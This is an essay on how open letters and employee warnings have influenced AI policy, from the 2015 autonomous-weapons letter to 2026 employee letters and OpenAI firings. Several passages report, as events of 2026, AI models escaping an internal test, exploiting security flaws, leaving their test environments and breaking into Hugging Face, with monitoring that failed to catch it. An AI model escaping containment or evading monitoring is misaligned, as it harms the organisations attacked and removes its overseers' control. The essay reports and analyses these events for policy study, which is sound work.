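A scientist who hasn't been invited onto a committee can still write an open letter and ask others to sign it. The signatories discussed here are mostly outsiders to the companies and governments they address, so they can't order anyone to comply and must rely on their reputations and numbers. Well-known names suggest that people who understand the subject are worried, and large numbers suggest that ignoring the signatories might be unpopular.

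Insiders also publish open letters, and they have more leverage than outsiders. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that staff at these companies urged the US government to slow AI development in July 2026. Employees can back up such a letter by resigning. Companies write open letters too. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* argues for a worldwide effort against AI-enabled cyberattacks, a cause the company can advance with its own products.

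Some open letters request a specific action, while other texts only state that a risk exists. Anyone can later check whether the recipient complied with a request, but people who share the concern and dislike the proposed remedy are less likely to sign. A statement that only describes a risk attracts more signatories, sometimes including people with the power to act, because signing commits them to nothing.

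| Text | What the signatories asked for | Who signed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons letter, July 2015 | A ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control | More than 4,500 AI and robotics researchers, with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk | Years of UN talks, no treaty |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Researchers, Musk, Steve Wozniak and tens of thousands of others | No halt; a sympathetic reply from EU legislators |
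| Extinction statement, May 2023 | No specific act | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Quotation by European leaders |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A conditional ban on developing superintelligence | Scientists, politicians from left and right, celebrities | No ban |
| AI and cybersecurity letter, October 2026 | Isolation of models that can hack, an international body, incident reports | 420 scientists | Too recent to tell |

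### Autonomous weapons, July 2015

Researchers presented the first of these letters, on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015. The signatories argued that if any major military power developed such weapons, an arms race would be almost inevitable. They also argued that the weapons would become cheap and reach terrorists and dictators because, unlike nuclear weapons, they would need no rare materials. They asked for a ban and compared AI researchers to chemists and biologists, most of whom have no wish to build chemical or biological weapons.

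Members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had already held their first meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in May 2014, after a campaign by human rights groups, so the letter can't have put the subject on the official agenda. In December 2016 they upgraded the talks to a formal group of governmental experts. The letter may have helped, since it showed diplomats that the people who would have to build such weapons objected to them. But the human rights campaign, a UN investigator's report and military progress on the technology also created pressure for formal talks.

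The UN expert group on autonomous weapons adopted eleven non-binding principles in 2019. It works by consensus, so a single state that wants the weapons can block a treaty, and Russia, for one, has opposed new binding rules. Frustrated governments turned to the UN General Assembly, where 152 countries voted in December 2023 for a resolution expressing concern about the weapons, and four voted against. The group's latest mandate was to prepare elements of a possible agreement before the convention's review conference in November 2026. More than eleven years after the letter, no treaty specifically restricts autonomous weapons.

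Signing an open letter can be a weak commitment. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed a 2015 letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. In February 2025 he co-wrote the post announcing Google's new AI principles, which dropped the company's promise not to develop AI for weapons.

### The pause letter, March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that had organised the 2017 Asilomar conference on AI, published its pause letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all AI laboratories to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter said that the pause should include every major developer, that outsiders should be able to verify it, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. It also asked governments for other measures, including dedicated regulators,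 independent audits and liability for harm.

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" drew more than 50,000 signatures in under two months. Some early signatures were fake, including one in the name of Xi Jinping, and the institute had to slow down and check them. Fake signatures are a serious problem if a letter's influence depends mainly on who signed it.

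No company paused. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) compared the letter to a starting gun for the AI race, as Meta and Amazon moved more resources into AI during the six months the pause would have covered. Musk, the most famous signatory, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July 2023. Google released a rival to GPT-4 that December, and Anthropic released one the following March.

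OpenAI is an unusual case because for a while it was arguably doing roughly what the letter asked. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But he presented this as the company's existing plan and criticised the letter for missing technical detail about where a pause was needed. OpenAI would have acted the same way without the letter, so anyone who counted compliance by dates alone would wrongly credit the signatories.

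The warning reached people who could act. It failed on the third condition, because each company had a reason not to act now. A laboratory that stopped while the others continued would lose customers and staff without making the world much safer. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely partly because the companies did not trust each other to join it. The letter asked for a pause that outsiders could verify, but nobody had a method for verifying one, and the organisers had no power to create such a method.

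#### Why people signed

Struckman and Kupiec, then at MIT, asked early signatories what they had meant by signing. They emailed 143 people, mainly the first hundred with public email addresses and nearly all the early signatories from MIT. Thirty-seven contributed, 21 of them through interviews.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought it was the wrong remedy. Most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Another signatory admitted not reading all of it.

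The signatories thought AI development was moving too fast, but they had different audiences in mind. Some were addressing the companies. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, said the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious", meaning that an executive who wanted to slow down could point to outside opinion. Others wanted to reach governments. Alan Winfield, a British roboticist, expected little from a thousand signatures and more from regulators. Others hoped the public would notice. None of those interviewed thought the free market could be fully trusted with AI, though they disagreed about how strict the rules should be.

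The sample was small and self-selected, and was gathered for a university course paper. The respondents spoke after it was clear that no pause was coming, so they may remember their aims as more modest than they were. But it is slightly embarrassing to admit signing a letter you mostly disagree with, which makes their answers easier to believe.

The finding suggests that the absence of a pause is a poor measure of what the signatories wanted. It also means that readers can't assume everyone who signed the letter agreed with it, and an official who counted a thousand experts in favour of a moratorium would have been wrong about many of them.

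### The extinction statement, May 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. It declares that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Because the statement was so short, anyone who signed had read it, and there was little room to agree with only part of it.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* makes no request of any company or government. Its stated purpose was to open up discussion and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Common knowledge here means that each expert knows about the danger and knows that the others know too, so a person who raises the subject no longer fears being the only one in the room who believes in it.

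The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI was newsworthy because of who signed it. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the scientists behind every version of GPT, and noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. The statement is a mixed case because an outside group organised it, but some of the most important signatories ran the companies creating the risk and did not slow their own work, though they could have.

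The executives may have signed because the statement did not require them to change anything, and the phrase "global priority" puts the burden on everyone. Signing may even have made their products look impressive. But when a company's own chief executive says that its technology could contribute to human extinction, the public has less reason to dismiss outsiders who say the same. The executives' names probably added a lot to belief, the second condition, but they added almost nothing to action.

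### What officials did with the 2023 letters

Politicians responded to both texts in writing or in speeches, which makes 2023 the best year for tracing uptake.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | Britain's National AI Strategy says the government takes the long-term risk of badly aligned, human-level AI seriously |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| Mid-March 2023 | Britain announces a taskforce on large AI models; leading EU legislators propose duties for the makers of general-purpose AI |
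| 22 March 2023 | The pause letter appears |
| 17 April 2023 | Twelve members of the European Parliament reply to it |
| 24 May 2023 | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May 2023 | The extinction statement appears |
| 7 June 2023 | Sunak announces an AI safety summit |
| 13 September 2023 | Ursula von der Leyen quotes the extinction statement |
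| 26 October 2023 | Sunak quotes it too |
| 1–2 November 2023 | The summit takes place at Bletchley Park |

In April 2023, the legislators negotiating the EU's AI Act, led by Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, replied to the letter. They wrote that they shared some of its concerns, though not its more alarmist statements, and agreed that powerful AI needed political attention. They promised to include rules for the most capable general-purpose models in the Act and asked European Commission President von der Leyen and President Biden to call a world summit.

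This is better evidence than a passing tribute, because the people replying were writing a binding rule at the time. The final Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. But the letter can't have started that work, because the Commission had proposed the Act in 2021 and the lead legislators had proposed duties for general-purpose AI a week or so before the letter appeared. The letter may have strengthened the legislators' position against governments and companies that wanted lighter rules, which is presumably why they answered it.

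Von der Leyen read the extinction statement aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament. She then suggested an international panel on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the IPCC, the climate panel. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, but this followed long negotiations over a wider agreement on digital technology, and many governments had asked for a panel. The statement's clearest effect is on the wording of the speech, which amounts to attention at the highest level and a modest contribution to the official agenda.

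People cite the British case as a success more often than any other. Sunak announced the summit eight days after the extinction statement, and in October he quoted the statement in a speech explaining the government's approach, while telling people not to lose sleep over the risk. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute at about the time of the summit, which led to the International AI Safety Report.

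The government's own account of the summit's origin, however, starts before the extinction statement. In its 7 June announcement, the government cited Sunak's conversations with business people and other leaders, including those at the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May, and the Downing Street meeting with the three chief executives. The official note of that meeting listed existential threats among the risks discussed. The three executives signed the extinction statement six days later, so Sunak had already heard the warning from them in person. Governments also rarely plan a summit in eight days, the time between the statement and the announcement. The statement probably made the announcement easier to explain to voters and reporters, but the private meeting is more likely to have influenced the decision.

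### ChatGPT or the letters?

Almost everyone agrees that officials talked about AI's dangers more in late 2023 than in late 2022, and disagrees about why.

Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, written six months after the pause letter, argued that the letter's organisers had failed to get a pause but might be succeeding in the longer term. The letter had helped make it normal to voice deep fears about AI. Voters then repeatedly told pollsters that they were worried, and the White House got companies to make safety commitments. On this view, a minister who mentioned human extinction in 2022 would have looked foolish, but after May 2023 could cite two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

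The rival explanation is that hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT or read about it, and could see without a letter that AI had advanced. The letters were partly a response to ChatGPT too. Hinton said in 2023 that the abilities of the latest language models had changed his mind about how soon AI might overtake people. If ChatGPT alarmed both the scientists and the politicians, the scientists' letters and the politicians' speeches would appear in the same months even if no politician had read a letter.

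Polls don't show whether the open letters or ChatGPT made Americans more worried about AI. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and 52% in August 2023. Either could explain the rise. The Center for AI Safety's press release for its statement cited a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity's future. The statement could not have caused that worry because the poll came first, but the pause letter could have.

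ChatGPT explains why AI reached the agenda at all, while the letters might explain why extinction did. Italy gives a rough idea of how a government could respond to the product alone. On 31 March 2023, with the pause letter all over the news, its data protection authority announced a temporary block on ChatGPT, citing a leak of users' data, the lack of a legal basis for collecting personal information and the lack of age checks. None of these reasons depended on the letter. By contrast, a prime minister who mentions extinction did not get the idea from using a chatbot.

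Three kinds of evidence would help to separate the explanations:

- **Government drafts and memos from the first half of 2023.** If British officials were already planning a summit on catastrophic risks before 22 March, neither letter was needed. If the plan first appears in June, the letters look more important.
- **Counts of news stories and parliamentary speeches by week.** A rise in references to human extinction that began with ChatGPT's release would favour the product. A jump after each letter that didn't fade would favour the letters.
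- **An experiment with officials.** Researchers could randomly show some a demonstration of a chatbot, some the statement with its signatories, and some both, and then ask which risks deserve staff and money. The trial with congressional offices shows that legislators' staff will take part in randomised studies.

Until someone produces this, the documents suggest that the letters played a limited role. British officials wrote about dangerous human-level AI in their 2021 strategy, before ChatGPT or the letters existed. But the same government did little about it for two years, and a prime minister put the subject at the centre of a summit only after the spring of 2023. Most plausibly, ChatGPT made the subject urgent, company heads and advisers raised concerns in private, and the letters gave politicians words they could safely repeat. On this account, the letters mattered least in deciding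 what rules to write, where the stakes were highest.

Anthony Aguirre, who organised the pause letter, told Axios that the commitments companies made at the White House in July 2023 were "not nearly up to the task". He hoped for American legislation in 2024, but it did not come.

### The superintelligence statement, October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement as short as the 2023 extinction statement, but with a specific demand, like the 2023 pause letter. Signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

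Hinton and Bengio signed again. The organisers also recruited people who agree on little else, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, Susan Rice, who served Presidents Obama and Biden, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people signed within weeks. Such a list, on which a senator of either party could find an ally, is an attempt to avoid the partisan split that has made climate science hard to use in Congress.

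The institute published a poll alongside the statement, in which 64% of American adults wanted superhuman AI either never built or not built until it was proven safe. The pollsters finished before the statement appeared, so the poll shows that many people already agreed with the signatories but not that the statement persuaded anyone. The institute also had an interest in the result.

No government has imposed the ban, and the companies have continued. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the extinction statement, agreeing publicly that AI might cause extinction. Two years later, none of them signed this call to ban building the kind of system that most worried the signatories. This clearly illustrates the trade-off between stating a risk and asking for action.

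The text also did not say who would judge that scientists had reached a consensus, or how an inspector would distinguish a forbidden project from a permitted one. An official who wanted to help could therefore have done nothing immediately except call for more discussion. A one-paragraph statement can't contain the detail of a treaty, though, and many good laws began as vague demands.

### The scientists' letter on containment, October 2026

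The most recent letter, *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), gave officials and companies much more to work with. Published on 13 October 2026 with 420 signatories, it responded to that summer's breaches, in which AI models had hacked outside organisations. By then Google had joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in disclosing the breaches (The Canadian Press, *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made*, 2026).

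The scientists made three recommendations:

1. Organisations that develop or test AI models able to carry out cyberattacks should adopt much stronger containment at once, and should begin by "airgapping" the models, which means cutting them off from the internet.
2. Governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise methods of alignment and containment that, unlike airgapping, allow a model some outside access. The body would also record containment failures.
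3. Organisations must report security incidents involving such failures to that body, which would eventually make them public.

A company or an auditor could check whether the company does the first. An airgapped model can't do much useful work on the internet, so the scientists proposed airgapping only as a starting point and wanted the new body to find safer ways to reconnect models. Airgapping would cost companies money, but far less than a general pause.

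The drafting also drew in people who disagree about the cause of the breaches. According to the letter, the breaches can be seen as evidence that AI systems have unpredictable aims or as an irresponsible lapse in ordinary security, and both need attention. Many signatories are computer-security researchers, such as Dan Boneh of Stanford University and Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon University, who would know how to build the containment they were asking for. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Riehl, 2026) reports that David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, told BetaKit that the group wrote it after talking with people in both fields.

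Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, although the text was deliberately worded to accommodate his argument that the incidents were mainly engineering failures.

*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (Reuters, 2026) reports that four days before the letter came out, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Six companies had recently signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures that had no formal enforcement, and the scientists argued that voluntary promises were not enough. *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes a similar appeal in September, when a separate group of more than 100 experts asked for independent oversight of the leading companies.

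Canada looked more promising. About two weeks before the letter, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, suggested an international "technology stability board" that would oversee testing and the release of models and would include incident reporting. The letter therefore can't have given him the idea. Some of the signatories could also reach the Canadian government without a letter. Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis lead research at the country's AI safety institute, and Gillian Hadfield had just joined the prime minister's advisory council on AI. If Canada does propose such a board, outsiders will find it hard to distinguish the letter's influence from the signatories' own influence.

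Britain's announcement of 30 November included prompt incident reporting, which resembles the letter's third recommendation, but Burnham credited others. Seven weeks is too short to judge the letter's request for a new international organisation. A company could airgap a model in that time, but there is no public evidence yet that any did so because of the letter.

### Does a failed demand make the next one weaker?

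One might argue that three ungranted requests have mainly taught companies that they can safely ignore letters with many famous signatories. On this argument, a letter has power because its recipient fears what the signatories might do next. When a company refuses and nothing happens to it, that fear goes away, and every later letter is easier to ignore. Hinton and Bengio have now signed so many letters that their names on another are hardly newsworthy.

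Reid Hoffman, an investor and co-founder of the AI company Inflection, made a related complaint about the pause letter. He told Axios that its authors were "virtue signaling" as if only they cared about humanity, and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

The letter did not bring about a pause, but there are two good reasons not to count that as a failure. First, most of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed were not trying to force one. Second, a demand that goes too far can make a smaller one look moderate. The European legislators could distance themselves from the letter's alarm and still use it as a reason for rules on powerful models, which is more comfortable than being the most worried people in the debate. By September 2023, Aguirre was describing the British summit as the best hope of slowing AI down, a much smaller aim than a six-month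 halt.

The second reply may also be too convenient, because organisers who choose their aim afterwards can make almost any result look like a success. Whether the objection holds depends on the audience. Companies learned in 2023 that they could carry on despite the pause letter, so Hoffman is probably right that it did little for its authors' standing with developers. Politicians were not refusing anything when they declined to impose a pause, and several found the letters useful. There is little sign that ignoring the pause letter made officials less willing to quote the extinction statement two months later.

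### Do letters about extinction distract from present harms?

Timnit Gebru, a co-author of the Gender Shades audit, was among the first to criticize the pause letter for neglecting present harms. The letter cited a well-known paper on the dangers of language models that Gebru had written with Emily Bender and two others. The four argued that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and ignored what companies were already doing. Their examples were the exploitation of workers, the use of people's data without permission, fake images and text that reinforce discrimination, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a similar criticism. The criticism depends on an unstated premise that concern is limited, so more worry about extinction means less worry about bias.

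Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that premise in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms, such as bias, or about its benefits, then asked how worried they were about each kind of risk. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms. Every group was more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

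This is good evidence about the public, because the participants did not choose what to read. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews support the same conclusion, since signatories of the supposedly distracting letter mostly talked about misinformation, lost jobs, badly paid data workers and the power of a few companies. But the experiments measured opinions shortly after people read a few headlines, so they could not detect a slower effect from years of coverage. The results also may not apply to parliamentary committees, which find it much harder to schedule two bills than a person does to worry about two problems.

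The objection is strongest when applied to officials' time. Britain focused its 2023 AI summit on the most advanced models and invited the companies that make them. Just before it opened, more than 100 trade unions, charities and other groups signed their own open letter to Sunak, calling the summit a missed opportunity because it had shut out the workers and communities AI was already affecting. They may have been right about who was invited, although the summit's final declaration did mention bias and privacy.

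The objectors would need to show that some rule on present harms failed or was delayed because officials were focused on the risk of extinction, and nobody has shown this convincingly. The most obvious place to look is the EU, whose legislators answered the pause letter while they were still negotiating the AI Act. They added duties for the most powerful models and kept the rules on AI in hiring, policing and credit from the 2021 proposal. When the EU postponed those rules in 2026, it cited the burden on companies and unfinished technical standards.

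## Warnings by employees of AI companies

A company can ignore a professor's open letter with few consequences, because the professor works for someone else. Employees who give the same warning know the company's systems, including unreleased models, and the company needs their labour.

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Until then, outsiders had no good way of learning that an OpenAI experiment was responsible. One of the models was also an internal prototype that no outside scientist could have studied. (Insiders can miss things too, as OpenAI's delay shows.)

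Employees face pressures that professors don't. The company pays them, owns the information they would need to make their case, and can dismiss them. Many hold shares, which may lose value if a warning slows the company.

### Does Belfield's account of employee power still hold?

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) examined campaigns by AI researchers between 2013 and 2019 and attributed their successes to a shared culture and high bargaining power.

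Belfield describes the culture of AI researchers using the idea of an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who agree about how their subject works, what counts as evidence and which policies they want. One example is the group of nuclear scientists and strategists who influenced the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. AI researchers attended the same few conferences, shared their work on the same free websites and felt responsible for how others used it. Epistemic communities tend to be most persuasive when an issue is new and uncertain, and when they are more united than their opponents.

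Employees have bargaining power when they can harm a company for refusing their demands and can themselves withstand the dispute. In 2018, AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and companies struggled to replace them. Researchers could also refuse to work with institutions that didn't employ them. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons.

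Belfield expected some sources of AI employees' influence to weaken. Universities were training more researchers, which would make each one easier to replace unless demand grew as fast. A larger workforce that had not spent years at the same conferences might be less united. Few employees belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements limited what they could say even after they left.

Demand did grow, at least for the best-known researchers, and by 2025 Meta was reportedly offering a few of them more than $100 million each. Employees made their most impressive use of bargaining power in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. A reader commenting on *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog about AI, cites this as the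 kind of employee letter that works, because it put pressure on the company's own leaders. It was not a risk warning, though, and if anything the staff overruled a board that was supposed to put safety before profit.

Smaller groups of employees have had less success. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 workers after sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. AI is also starting to do the work that made employees hard to replace. Nolan reports that Anthropic said in June 2026 that its models were writing the large majority of the code added to its codebase. Engineers who threaten to walk out have less leverage over a company whose AI systems can do much of the engineering, and thezvi expects AI employees' leverage to decline over time.

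It has become harder to judge how far employees of AI companies share a culture. OpenAI had a few hundred employees when it released ChatGPT and more than 10,000 by July 2026, so most of them can't know each other. But more than a thousand people from rival companies signed the same statement that month. Belfield's account probably still holds for senior researchers but is now weaker for everyone else.

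The paper's appendix also describes veto players, people whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. If a company needs its researchers for a new military project, they can stop it by refusing to work on it. They have no such veto over something the company is already doing, such as racing its competitors. This suggests that employees will succeed more often when they refuse a new project than when they ask for a new precaution.

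The table lists the channels available to an employee with a warning, in roughly the order in which a cautious person would try them.

| Channel | Who hears the warning first | What record remains | What the employee risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report | Managers, executives or the board | Messages that outsiders rarely see | A stalled career or dismissal |
| Outside evaluator | An independent group that the company has let in | Often a published report | An accusation of sharing secrets |
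| Joint letter | The employer, the government or the public | The text and any names | Less, if many colleagues sign |
| Public resignation | Anyone who follows the news | The statement | Salary, shares and access to information |

### Reporting a danger inside the company

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Business Standard, 2026), a republished New York Times story, reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

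The warning met the first condition, since it reached the people in charge. The executives did not dispute the danger in their reported reply, so they may have believed it. But they had no reason to act at that moment, and the release date discouraged them from doing so.

The newspaper saw the emails, which makes this better evidence than a later recollection. But journalists looked for earlier warnings because a disaster had happened, and faults that managers fix promptly after an employee reports them rarely make the news. The public record therefore makes internal reporting look less effective than it is, and nobody outside the companies can say by how much. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story, OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had internal channels for safety concerns, took every report seriously and had slowed some of its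 AI research.

Better monitoring might not have been enough. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Someone would still have had to read the new alerts and be willing to stop a test because of them.

Other employees had been warning about ordinary security, meaning the protection of OpenAI's secrets from spies and thieves. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), citing five people familiar with the matter, reports that staff had raised the problem with top leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT came out in 2022. They complained that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work.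 Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

OpenAI disputes part of this, saying that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted code repositories and that its main repository does not contain its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Its spokeswoman said the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed its security programme was working.

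In August 2026, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. The move came after years of warnings but only weeks after the company disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the breach is the likelier cause. The warnings may still have helped the engineers decide what to fix first, as the Gender Shades research influenced what companies gave up after the protests of 2020.

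### Working with an outside evaluator

An employee who can't persuade a manager may be able to show the problem to independent evaluators the company has invited in. These evaluators can publish findings that an employee would have to keep secret, and their careers don't depend on the company. But the company still decides which evaluators to admit, for how long, and what they may see.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let researchers from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records. Their report in late August described the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Evaluators also tested how OpenAI monitors its agents, and METR published that review in October 2026. By then, OpenAI had widened its monitoring.

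About three weeks before the review came out, OpenAI fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the breach, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not link the firings to METR or the breach.

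The three give different accounts. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

Wang's case is about her access to an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that she had this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. They write that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. They also deny being behind a leak of information about harder-to-monitor models to a news site.

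On 9 October OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment. A company often can't publish the details of a personnel case, and people who have just lost their jobs have reasons to present themselves well. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell who is right.

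Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that company policy on the breach investigation was developing as it went along, and that if last month's normal conduct can now get someone fired, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". A safety researcher who believes this will tell evaluators less, even if OpenAI had good grounds. The company could address the problem by writing down what employees may share and with whom, which is one of the letter's requests.

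The letter also asks OpenAI to keep the promise Altman made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. NPR reports that OpenAI said it remained committed to this, and that one of its research leaders "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations in a memo. Evidence that OpenAI is providing this access will have to come from the evaluators.

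### Signing a joint letter

A complaint from three thousand employees is much harder to dismiss than a complaint from one. Unlike an internal email, a joint letter also shows worried employees how many others share their concern.

#### Project Maven, 2018

In March 2018 news broke that Google was helping the US Department of Defense with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. In April about 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing the work. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that included a promise not to build weapons. Belfield notes that in October Google also withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract.

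Project Maven is the best case for the joint letter. The employees asked their own employer for something specific that it could do alone, and they got it within about two months. Google probably wouldn't have stopped otherwise, since leaked emails suggested that it had expected the work to grow. Maven also fits the idea that employees can veto a project, because Google needed some of the people who objected and the contract was small relative to its other business.

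The protest changed what Google did for several years, but not permanently. Google won a share of a later Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022 and dropped the weapons promise when it issued new principles in February 2025. Belfield thought the protest had perhaps permanently complicated the relationship between the US military and technology companies, which proved too hopeful. The military continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir.

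In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff according to Time magazine, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. The Maven signatories had been about 3.5% of the employees of Google's parent company. Google kept its contracts. Military work had become more valuable and more common among its rivals, so refusing it would have cost the company more than before.

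This method is also tiring. In the same year as the Maven protest, two employees circulating a letter against Google's censored search engine for China complained of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole", because staff had to organise from scratch against each new project.

#### A Right to Warn, 2024

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of them were from OpenAI, including Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the five witnesses at the Senate's "Rogue AI" hearing in September 2026. They were asking for protection for anyone who wanted to give a warning. They wanted companies to:

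- stop using agreements that forbid employees to criticise the company over risks;
- create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- not retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed.

In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise before the letter appeared. Credit for this change belongs mainly to the reporting and to the people who had refused to sign, including Kokotajlo.

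The letter more plausibly influenced the law, but its effect is hard to isolate. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would forbid companies from punishing employees who report AI security flaws or violations. It had not passed by the end of 2025. California's SB 53 became law, and requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell directors about the reports. These requirements resemble what the thirteen asked for, but before the letter came out, the senator behind the law had put whistleblower protections in SB 1047, a bill that was later vetoed. The European Union's whistleblower rules were due to cover breaches of its AI Act from August 2026.

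SB 53 protects only employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the most serious safety risks, and only when they report to government authorities or to certain people inside the company. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives might have been covered if they had such jobs. Someone who lost a job over what they told an outside evaluator probably would not be covered, because the law doesn't list evaluators among the people who can receive a protected report. The law also does little to protect employees who warn the public directly, which is the right claimed in the letter's title.

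#### Pacing the Frontier, July 2026

The largest joint letter by AI employees appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) states that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that the result could outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...".

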